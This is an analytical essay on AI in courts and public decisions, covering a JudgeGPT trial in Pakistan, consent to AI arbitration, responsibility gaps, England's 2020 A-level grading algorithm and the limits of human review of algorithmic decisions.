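Pakistan doesn't publish court records judge by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues used records for whole districts to test whether courts resolved more cases. They compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024. In the median district that share was about 20%, and the estimated gain was 1,848 more cases resolved in a year, or 6.3%. Judges did not report working longer hours.

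The estimate is surprisingly large. If the whole gain came from the 20% of judges who had the training, each of them must have resolved about

$$\frac{6.3\%}{20\%} \approx 32\%$$

more cases. Yet in the first 40 weeks these judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each, or about five a week. It is hard to see how five prompts a week could raise a judge's output by a third. Perhaps they passed on what they had learned to colleagues. Or perhaps districts with many early participants were already improving, since the share of trained judges depended partly on how many had enrolled, which the researchers did not randomise. They compared each district with its own past, and their main conclusions survived several statistical checks, but they had records for only one year after the training. JudgeGPT probably did help courts resolve more cases, though perhaps not by as much as 6.3%.

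Faster courts don't help litigants whose cases are decided wrongly. The rate of appeals did not rise and may have fallen slightly, but this is limited evidence that the decisions were right. People appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, and a well-written judgment may discourage someone who should have won. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but they will take years to appear.

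Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the course, without telling it which was which. It chose the later opinion in 59% of pairs in the targeted group and 42% in the control group. A GPT model might favour prose that another GPT model helped to write, but two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). The researchers found no sign of more biased language about women or religion. These findings are reassuring about how the judgments are written, but they don't show whether the judges decided the cases correctly.

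### Helping a judge and replacing one

JudgeGPT never decided a case, so the trial can't show whether its rulings would have been better than the judges'. The trial does show which tasks the researchers considered safe to give the model. The targeted course moved judges towards using it to improve and summarise text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to check and the model is more likely to make something up. A court that replaced its judges with the model would need it to answer those questions.

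*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool in their work and 30% reported using AI for legal research. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* describes a panel whose speakers agreed that language models should not have the final word in a dispute, though several thought them useful to lawyers and judges.

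But a model that helps a judge can come close to deciding the case. In his lecture, Posner mentioned a federal appeals judge who asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful and disclosed that he had asked, but the case was decided on other grounds. If it had depended on the meaning of that word, the model's answer might have determined who paid, even though a judge would have signed the ruling.

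To test directly whether a model could replace judges, researchers could give some real disputes to the model and others to judges, then ask experienced lawyers to review all the rulings without knowing which were the model's. A good result for the model would not satisfy everyone. Posner said of cases that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ..." The test would also be hard to justify if the litigants hadn't agreed to take part.

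## Does the parties' consent make a machine's decision legitimate?

If both litigants had agreed to let a model decide their case, the loser could hardly complain that no judge had heard it. In arbitration, two parties already agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute, and the winner can ask a court to enforce the ruling, called an award. Even a stranger can order one party to pay the other if both have asked him to settle the matter. Perhaps a program could get its authority from the parties in the same way.

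### Vos's condition

In an August lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) argued that machines should not make judicial decisions without the parties' "fully informed consent". Vos was then Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. He uses language models daily and thinks lawyers and judges have no choice but to embrace them. He also expects machines to decide some kinds of case in some places, perhaps starting with damages for personal injury or the value of a shareholder's stake, where much of the work is calculation.

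His reasoning is partly legal, as he believes that people have a deeply entrenched right to a human judge, which only legislation could remove. He also points out that most countries have neither built models for this job nor tested them for reliability and bias. He thinks people may need days or months to understand and accept a conclusion that a machine reaches in seconds, and that they will want another person to explain it. He would like lawyers to settle the limits soon, before they are set by default as people automate to save money.

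Consent addresses some of these worries better than others. Parties can waive a right by consenting, if the law allows that, but their consent can't make an untested model reliable. That is presumably why Vos wants the consent to be informed. A litigant who presents his case second would want to know, for example, that the order of the evidence can change some models' verdicts. Most people have a rough idea of how other people go wrong, but not of how a model does, so the parties need such information about a model even though nobody tells them how often a human arbitrator gets things wrong.

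Vos sees no objection in principle to a machine deciding between competent commercial parties. Cases are harder when one side drafted the agreement, or when a person agreed because she couldn't afford anything else.

### Sixty million disputes on eBay

Vos cites eBay as evidence that people already accept decisions by machines. He told his audience that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours and that 90% of them, "we are told", need no human intervention, but he gave no source. The figure of 60 million is at least eleven years old, though it may still be roughly right. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, used it in a 2015 report on online dispute resolution.

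The numbers also cover different things. A buyer whose parcel never arrived, or who got a blue coat instead of a red one, reports the problem on the site. The seller then has a few days to offer a refund or a replacement. If that fails, either of them can ask eBay to decide, and eBay can make the seller pay. A seller who sends a refund before then has resolved the dispute without eBay's staff, but no machine has ruled on anything. The two figures together imply that 54 million disputes were resolved without human intervention, and many of those may be such refunds.

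Buyers and sellers accept the arrangement when they sign up, by agreeing to terms that few of them read, so their consent is far from fully informed. That still doesn't seem very objectionable for someone buying a coat, who has little at stake and can usually sue the seller if she cares enough. A seller who makes her living on eBay is in a weaker position, since she can refuse the terms only by giving up her customers.

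### An arbitrator made from 1,500 awards

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit, asks for consent much more openly. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without witnesses. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, calls this the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. The association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI business of the consultancy McKinsey. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the system was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined with examples labelled by experts.

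Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes through these steps:

1. The claimant files a short account of the dispute online and pays $2,500.
2. The respondent has 10 business days to agree to the procedure. If he refuses, the claimant gets the $2,500 back. If their contract already provided for arbitration by the association, the case continues under its ordinary rules.
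3. The claimant submits her evidence and arguments, the respondent submits his, and the claimant may reply. Each has 10 business days.
4. The AI arbitrator summarises what they submitted, and both parties can comment on the summaries.
5. The AI arbitrator picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. A party who objects to that person, for bias for instance, gets another.
6. The AI arbitrator drafts an award with brief reasons.
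7. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's public page about the system, the parties never see the draft or the analysis of the key issues behind it. They can therefore object that a summary leaves out an invoice, for example, but not that the draft misreads clause 12 of the contract. After signing, the human arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The parties also agree that the arbitrator and the association are not liable for anything they do in the case.

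How the association describes the process matters for informed consent. Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI arbitrator. On the public page, the AI acts "mainly as an analytical and summarizing tool", which understates its role, since it drafts the award. In both descriptions, the association promises that a person will review the result. If arbitrators began to sign drafts without reading them, the parties would no longer get what they had agreed to, whatever the contract said.

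The system is for low-value cases, but Vos could not tell whether the limit was $25,000 or $50,000, and the rules contain no figure. The $2,500 fee is a tenth of a $25,000 claim but half of a $5,000 one, so a homeowner in a small dispute with her roofer would gain little from using the system.

### Both sides have to say yes

As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had produced no awards, partly because both parties must agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel. The association has since opened it to commercial disputes. On its page, the association still advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, but gives no count of cases.

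Those savings were first reported from "early testing", not real disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association told the law firm it expected an award in 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a saving of 40–50%, about twice the advertised one. If everyone uses each basic deadline in full, with no extensions and no counterclaim, the award comes 45 business days (nine weeks) after filing, not counting the stage for comments. Most of that time is allotted to the parties, so a faster arbitrator can't save much of it.

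The low take-up is not surprising. A lawyer writing on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, could not remember one dispute in which both sides wanted to arbitrate, in over twenty years of practice. People who are owed money usually want a quick decision, but those who owe it often don't. Since the AI arbitrator needs Romeo's consent, he can turn it down simply because a slower procedure lets him keep Abram's 20 for longer.

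This is awkward for anyone who supports automated decisions because they are cheap and also thinks consent makes them legitimate. Abram would benefit most from a cheap decision, but he can get one only if Romeo agrees. The obvious solution is for them to agree before any dispute arises, when neither knows who will end up owing the other. A builder and a developer who sign a clause agreeing to this in advance, with their lawyers present, have consented about as fully as anyone does to a contract.

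### What happens when nobody asked

An arbitrator in Quebec did something similar without the parties' agreement. He dismissed a housing provider's C$1,225,000 claim against a public health authority because the contract allowed 90 days to submit a dispute and the notice came three years after the dispute arose. The result may have been right, but Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law* reports that his award relied on an article nobody could trace, four court decisions that did not exist, and a fifth that was irrelevant. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled the award, finding that he had delegated his authority to the AI.

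According to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*, the judge considered the nature of the breach, whether it had affected the integrity of the proceedings, and its impact on the award. The court did not hold that every use of AI invalidates an award. But the general objection applies even when no cases are invented. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* argues that when AI produces the reasoning in the essential parts of an award, the procedure is probably no longer the one the parties agreed to. They chose a particular person for his judgement.

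Consent matters here because parties who use the AI arbitrator have agreed that a machine will draft the reasoning. They can't complain about the drafting as such, but they could still complain if the human arbitrator hadn't reviewed it. Neither the Quebec case nor *LaPaglia v. Valve* involved the association's system. In *LaPaglia*, an American case, a party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that a federal court dismissed that petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

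The parties' agreement may not be enough in some countries. Gowling WLG, another law firm, points out that French law requires a human arbitrator. In the United States, the law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg that it is questionable whether courts would enforce an award that no person had signed off on.

### Clauses in standard contracts

The association expects the AI arbitrator to eventually handle consumer and employment disputes, Bloomberg reports. Few consumers or employees negotiate an arbitration clause. They accept it in a standard contract, often years before any dispute, and give up much of their right to appeal as well as their right to have a judge decide the case. American courts can overturn an award for bias, misconduct or exceeding the arbitrator's powers, but they generally can't review the arbitrator's reasoning, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg. A worker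 who loses because the arbitrator misunderstood her contract usually can't appeal.

The association's present rules protect her to some extent. A clause that only names the association does not commit her to the AI arbitrator, because she must agree again once a case begins. She can refuse the AI arbitrator, but she must still go to arbitration. It is less clear whether she could refuse if the contract named the AI arbitrator itself. The rule that lets a respondent refuse makes no exception for people who agreed beforehand, but Quinn Emanuel treats agreement in advance as one of the two ways to consent. The lawyer writing on Mondaq asks whether a mandatory clause will be enforceable.

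An invented company shows why the worker's signature would mean so little. Suppose it has 1,000 disputes a year with its customers, each over $2,000. Human arbitrators decide for the company half the time, and a model would do so 55% of the time. Putting the model in its standard contract would win the company 50 more disputes, worth $100,000 a year. A customer who has a 1% chance of ever being in a dispute would lose, on average,

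$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times \$2{,}000 = \$1.$$

A customer would be wasting her time if she read the clause, let alone argued about it. All the customers have agreed, and each behaved sensibly, but we can't tell from their agreement whether the model is fair to them.

Companies already have this advantage with human arbitrators, whose past awards they may know well. A model could make it easier to get. The association sells a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same analytical reasoning to predict a result from one party's submission. It is meant to help a party assess a case or prepare a settlement, and it may help somebody with one dispute do that. A company with hundreds of disputes could use it to learn how the model tends to rule, and then propose the AI arbitrator only where it expects to win. An independent tester could also use the tool to expose bias, by submitting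 matched cases that differ only in the parties' roles.

The best protection for the weaker party is to ask for her consent after the dispute has begun, when she has a reason to read the terms, and to leave the ordinary procedure open to her. But if the company also consents only at that point, it can refuse whenever delay suits it, which brings back Romeo's veto. A one-sided clause would avoid both problems. The company would promise in its standard contract to accept the AI arbitrator whenever a customer chose it, and the customer would choose only after a dispute had begun. The company would have little ground to object that it had not consented, because it wrote the clause.

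### The price of refusing

Vos thinks people will come to accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes "on economic grounds". He also wants their consent to be free, and these can pull apart. Suppose Abram is in the right about his 20. A judge would see this 95% of the time, but going to court would cost him 8 that he can't recover. A free program would see it 90% of the time. On average he ends up with

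$$0.95 \times 20 - 8 = 11 \text{ from the judge,} \qquad 0.90 \times 20 = 18 \text{ from the program.}$$

He chooses the program, although it makes twice as many mistakes. His choice shows that the program is better for him than an expensive court, but not that he thinks a machine should decide his case. If going to court cost him only 0.5, he would get 18.5 and choose the judge.

A bad alternative doesn't always make consent invalid. A patient who agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die has still consented. But the surgeon did not cause her illness, whereas a government decides how much to spend on its courts. If it adds a program and keeps the courts as they were, Abram has one more option, and nobody has wronged him by offering it. If it then closes courtrooms because most people choose the program, the next claimant's choice is less free than his was. Judging her consent therefore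 means asking both whether she clicked "I agree" and whether refusing would leave her as well off as if the program had never existed.

By this test the association's rules do fairly well at present, since a claimant whose opponent refuses gets her fee back and, if there was an arbitration clause, can still use the ordinary procedure. That could change if the ordinary procedure became slower or more expensive for small claims. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries about the drift towards traditional arbitration for large claims and machines for small ones. This division would be fair if people with small claims preferred it and could still go to a person at a reasonable price, but much less fair if the machine were their only option.

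### Patients cannot opt out

Vos's condition makes sense only where two people can settle a matter between themselves, and that excludes some disputes. Divorcing parents, for example, might both agree to let a program decide where their daughter will live, but she hasn't agreed.

Everyone on a waiting list is in the daughter's position. A patient who needs a liver can decline a particular organ or leave the list, but she can't stay on it and opt out of the score. If she asked for a doctor to rank her instead, the doctor would have to compare her with patients the formula had ranked, and moving her up would push back someone who hadn't agreed to the change. Requiring unanimous consent wouldn't help, because each patient would then have a veto, including those who do well under the present formula.

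Her joining the list also does not count as agreement. It shows that she wants a liver, but not that she accepts the five-year limit on predicted survival. Her alternative is to go without a transplant, and no health service can make that a minor loss.

Some philosophers would say that a patient would have agreed to the formula for allocating organs if she had considered it before knowing her age or illness. That may be a good argument that the formula is fair, but she can still dispute it, which would be harder if she had actually consented. For organs and housing, then, the authority has to come from something other than the individual claimants' consent, such as a public process like the one that rewrote the American kidney formula.

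### Do people find machine judges fair?

Experiments have mostly measured whether people regard a machine judge as fair, rather than whether the parties' consent makes its decisions legitimate. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human judge or an AI judge. They rated the human judge's proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing or produced a decision that people could interpret, and in some circumstances people thought the AI judge no less fair than the human one.

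The gap seemed to come more from doubts that the machine would be accurate and thorough than from doubts that the litigant would have a chance to speak. If so, it should shrink as people see machines decide well, and Vos expects the same. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it came out before ChatGPT, when few participants could have used anything like a current language model. They were also judging imaginary cases, so none of them had lost anything.

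Newer evidence comes from people who work in the field. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026) reported that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. This comparison can't show whether using AI increased their trust, as the title suggests, because people who already trust a tool are more likely to use it. The finding also concerns arbitration professionals, not the parties who could lose the cases.

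Acceptance of this kind is an attitude, and it doesn't establish that the decider has the right to bind people, which is what legitimacy requires. People may be angry at a fair ruling because they lost, or satisfied with an unfair one because they never learned what they were owed. If an AI court invited litigants to describe how the dispute had affected them and then deleted what they wrote, its fairness ratings would probably rise, although nothing they wrote could affect a ruling. Acceptance still has practical value, since people are more willing to obey a court they regard as fair. Low acceptance can also cast doubt on consent. If most people would refuse a machine judge when refusing left them no worse off, those who agree when refusing would leave them much worse off have probably not agreed freely.

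The American Arbitration Association has given both trust and legitimacy as reasons for keeping a human arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel quotes it as acknowledging that "no one is going to trust" a system that produces an answer two seconds after someone presses a button. The association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) says human judgment "gives the process legitimacy". A human arbitrator's signature on the AI's draft may be enough to win people's trust, provided nobody finds out how little he read, but to make the award legitimate he has to know the case well enough to reject the draft.

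## Can anyone be held responsible? Designers, public bodies and human reviewers

If an arbitrator signs a draft he hasn't read, the loser can at least blame him. Many automated decisions go out without anyone's signature. If the council's model ranks Nadia too low because she once refused a flat, the programmer has never heard of her, the official only followed the list, and the model can't be punished. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed in such cases. Others think several people can be, and that each would prefer to pass the responsibility to someone else.

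### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines, which holds each party responsible for what it controls. The operator answers for what he does with a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if the machine has a flaw.

Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since they were installed. The manufacturer can't eliminate such errors either, because the lifts learn by trying things that sometimes fail.

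Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies similar reasoning to a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits a war crime. Its programmers warned the army of the risk and could not control what the weapon learned. The commander sent it into battle but did not pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless unless it could suffer. Put together, the argument runs:

1. A person can fairly be blamed for a harm only if she knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it.
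2. The people who build a learning machine can't predict or control its particular decisions.
3. The people who use it often can't either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
4. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish the machine.
5. So for some of the harm it does, no one can fairly be blamed.

Sparrow thinks this would make such weapons unethical. He argues that the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that is and why they were killed. Someone who loses a home or a donor liver to another claimant could ask for much the same, even though nobody has attacked her. Matthias doesn't think society can give up learning machines, so he wants morality and law to adapt to the responsibility gap.

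Matthias's argument does not apply to most scoring formulas. He holds that when a programmer writes every instruction, any errors are always the programmer's. A housing model that a company trains once and freezes is a harder case. Nobody chose its weights, but its owner can test it on thousands of old files before using it to rank anyone.

Those tests make the second premise less important than it looks. Suppose they show that the model wrongly turns down 5% of applicants with a good claim. A council that uses it on 1,000 such people knows that about 50 of them will be refused a home they were owed, though it doesn't know which 50. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge because a statistical fact is no guarantee against a particular error. That may be a fair point about one lift and one executive, but a public body that decides thousands of claims by the same rule has accepted that error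 rate, so it can't reasonably claim that the 50 wrong refusals were unexpected.

In a similar case that Sparrow discusses, a commander who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow doubts that the comparison works for a weapon that really makes its own choices, since the commander's orders no longer determine what it does. But the commander did decide to let it choose. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter that denies the gap, concludes that designers who can't predict a system's decisions must think even more carefully than other engineers about what might go wrong.

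There may still be nobody to blame for harms that no reasonable test would have revealed. Such harms also occur with machines that don't learn. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

### Several people can answer for one decision

The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that whoever adopts a system answers for it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority it gets, what evidence they keep and which risks they accept. Making them liable can lead them to make those choices more carefully.

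Writing about public offices, Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people mistake a machine for a moral agent. They argue that these sinks come from decisions about the technology and the institution, and that AI does not make them inevitable. For example, an agency that buys a system without proper records has chosen to be unable to explain its decisions later.

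Blaming the organisation can still let everyone inside it escape blame. Large systems involve many people who each did a little, which makes responsibility hard to divide. This is known as the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. It is hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody deserves any. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap in AI is always either this problem or the question of whether a group can itself be responsible.

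Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, claims that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think very badly of the driver if he called it bad luck and drove home. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did everything right.

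Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Together, their choices caused a crash that neither would have caused alone. In his view, both must answer to the victims, and neither is excused or made less responsible by the other's involvement.

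In Nadia's case, then, the person who trained the model on past refusals, the manager who bought it and the official who used it all owe her an answer. That seems right, but it may not help her much. Kiener allows that "I did my best, but I failed" may be a sufficient answer from someone who was clearly not at fault. Nadia could hear that from all three and still have no flat. Kiener has shown that there is no gap in answerability, but Matthias was worried about blame, and a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame.

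Before it starts using the model, a council could require one office to correct wrong rankings and pay for the harm they cause, regardless of who is at fault. This would deal with much of the problem. Nadia would not have to wait while Carol and Dan's counterparts argued about their shares of the responsibility. Even Danaher, who welcomes some gaps in blame, could accept this arrangement.

### How England graded its A-levels in 2020

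A-levels are the exams that most applicants to English universities take at 18. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that the spread of grades was similar to earlier years.

Examiners had always kept the national spread of grades fairly steady, but a pupil's own exam paper decided her place in it. Without papers, the instruction turned grading into something close to allocation. The number of As was roughly fixed, so if one pupil in a class got one, another probably wouldn't.

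Ofqual asked schools for the grade each pupil would have been likely to get, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Its 2020 interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications in summer 2020*, explains what the model did with them. For each subject at each school, it went through these steps:

1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in that subject in the previous three years.
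2. It compared this year's class with the earlier ones by their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and moved the expected grades up or down accordingly.
3. It gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which moved some pupils who were close to one.

The second step used the formula

$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

$P_k$ is the share of this year's class who should get grade $k$, and $C_k$ is the share of earlier classes who got it. $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the shares that GCSE results would predict for this year's class and for earlier classes, and $r$ is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could match.

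Suppose a history class has 20 pupils. Over the last three years, nobody at the school got an A*, the top grade, and one pupil in 20 failed. This year's GCSE results match those of earlier classes, so $q_k = p_k$ and the past shares are left unchanged. Before the national adjustment, nobody gets an A*, however good she is, and the pupil at the bottom of the ranking fails, even if her teacher predicted a C. Her own work has affected only her place in the ranking and, through her GCSEs, the class average.

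The method was different for small classes, because the results of three earlier pupils are a poor guide to a fourth's. The model used the teachers' grades where there were five pupils or fewer, mixed the two methods between five and 15, and ignored the teachers' grades above that. The count also took account of the size of earlier classes. This was statistically sensible, but teachers had generally been generous, so pupils in small classes benefited more. Fee-paying schools have more small classes, and their share of grades at A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at state comprehensives.

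Pupils in England got their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three. It had raised 2.2%. Pupils could not appeal on their own, and their schools could appeal only on narrow grounds. After four days of protest, Ofqual and the government withdrew the model's grades. Every pupil received the teachers' grade, or the model's if that was higher. Psyche reports that the International Baccalaureate also estimated grades that summer, for 175,000 students, and gave them no appeal against the predictive part.

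The withdrawal also left some pupils worse off. Afterwards, about 38% of grades were A or A*, up from about 25% in 2019. Popular university courses had more applicants who had met their offers than places, so some had to wait a year. Pupils with strict teachers got lower grades than equally good pupils with generous ones.

### A gap or an evasion?

Later that month Prime Minister Boris Johnson told schoolchildren that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The people involved fared very differently.

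| Person | Part in the grades | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Williamson, education secretary | Cancelled the exams and set the aim | Kept his post until September 2021 |
| Sally Collier, chief regulator | Ran Ofqual, which designed the model | Resigned in August 2020 |
| Roger Taylor, chair of Ofqual | Led its board | Apologised, and left at the end of 2020 |
| Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant | Headed the department that advised Williamson | Left on 1 September 2020, after Johnson called for new leadership |

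None of the conditions for a responsibility gap held. The formula did not change after Ofqual wrote it, and it did what its designers intended. Ofqual had every grade before the pupils did. Ministers had plenty of warning. The House of Commons Education Committee had said in July that the system might be unfair to disadvantaged pupils, and Scotland had dropped the results of a similar system on 11 August, two days before the English results came out. Ministers also had control, since they were able to reverse the policy over a weekend.

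Johnson's description was an evasion. A mutation is a change nobody chose, but Williamson had chosen the aim and Ofqual had chosen the method. Within a fortnight of the results, two senior officials were leaving their posts, while Williamson, whose instruction they had been carrying out, stayed for another year.

Ofqual shares responsibility with Williamson. In September 2020 Taylor told the Education Committee that Ofqual had first advised holding the exams with pupils spaced apart, and that the minister had cancelled them without consulting it further. But Ofqual then built the system. Taylor said the fundamental mistake was believing the public would ever accept it. Ofqual was partly to blame for that mistake. It had tested its model on the 2019 results, but teachers hadn't ranked pupils that year, so it used the order of their actual exam marks. The test therefore couldn't show how well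 the model would work with teachers' rankings, which it would have to use. Ofqual also knew what the rule for small classes would do. Its case is much more like the ferry than like Matthias's lifts.

Some of the wrong grades were nobody's fault. Without exams, nobody could have found out what each pupil would have scored, so any minister would have had to accept thousands of errors. But people could fairly blame the government and Ofqual for putting the national spread of grades ahead of individual pupils, and for giving those pupils no usable way to object.

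### How well people check the machine

After a failure like this, the usual proposal is to have a person check each decision, which helps only if that person notices when the machine is wrong.

A large experiment for the European Commission's research centre suggests that human reviewers often don't prevent AI systems from discriminating. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an ordinary AI system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. They followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and it mattered less than which system they were given. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews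 also showed that they needed guidance on when to override the recommendations. The applicants were not real, and people might take more care with real ones, although they would also have less time.

Judges in a working court behaved less passively. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge would see a risk assessment before setting bail. The assessments did not detectably improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, but replacing the judge with either the risk score or an early language model would have made those decisions worse.

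Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found nearly the opposite in another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. In cases where judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

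These results conflict less than they seem to, because whether a reviewer helps depends on how good the machine is and whether she has information it lacks. Whether Huq's doubt about appeals holds depends on the same two things. A law that only requires "a human in the loop" addresses neither, so it would treat the judges in the top 10% and the judges who overrode at random as the same safeguard.

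### A thousand draft judgments

Reviewers may also have too much to review. Vos thinks that if a judge receives 1,000 machine decisions, time and money pressures will inevitably lead her to approve them. He points out that AI can produce its advice much faster than a judge can check it, and that judges are likely to check less as confidence in the programs grows.

The arithmetic supports him. At ten minutes a file, 1,000 files take 167 hours, or just over four working weeks. Suppose 2% of the drafts are wrong. The chance that the first 50 contain no error at all is

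$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%,$$

so a conscientious judge may well spend her first day finding nothing. By the third week she will probably be reading faster. This is how automation bias can develop in someone who is neither lazy nor especially trusting.

Vos also notes that official guidance in many countries makes judges personally responsible for their decisions, with or without AI. The principle is hard to fault, but it makes a judge who has a week to sign 1,000 drafts responsible for errors she had no real chance to find.

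In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. The pilots made mistakes, but an account that stops there leaves out the people who designed a system that needed the pilots only when it was failing.

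Collier does not fit this description very well, because she ran the body that designed the grading model and had far more control than an operator. A clerk who has to approve a fraud flag every two minutes fits it exactly. The human arbitrator who signs the AI arbitrator's drafts might also fit it if his caseload grew. Sparrow raised this difficulty in 2007 when he asked whether a pilot is responsible for shooting at a target that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile.

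In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that provide for human oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them. He also argues that, by assuming people can do it, the policies legitimise systems that an agency would otherwise have to defend. If a model is too unreliable to decide whether someone loses her benefits, adding a reviewer who can't spot its errors makes it look acceptable without making it reliable. The agency and the company that sold the model can then both blame the reviewer for its errors.

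Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm for the task at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One objection is that poor review can still be better than none. In Michigan, false findings of fraud were about half as common when people worked with the software, which helped those who were spared. Green could answer that the system should never have been running, with or without staff, and that involving them made it easier to keep going. Vos also warns against holding AI to a standard that we don't apply to people. No agency has to prove that its officials are accurate before they start work. That is true, but a bad model affects every claimant at once, so it seems reasonable to ask for evidence that it is accurate before it is in use everywhere.

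### When a review is real

The reviewer needs enough time to reach her own view of the case. An agency can work out how much by timing officials who decide similar cases without seeing a draft decision. If they take 40 minutes and the reviewer gets four, she is not deciding the case again. She might still do something useful in four minutes, such as checking that the file belongs to the right person, but then the agency should describe her job as making those checks.

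She also needs information that did not come from the machine. The best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score while deciding which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had the details of the call and could look at the family's records for themselves. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary of a case can't notice what the summary left out. Schmitz and Bryson would allow AI in a public office only if the people who work with it can verify that it is functioning correctly. They don't require those people to understand the model's inner workings, as long as they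 can compare its inputs with its outputs.

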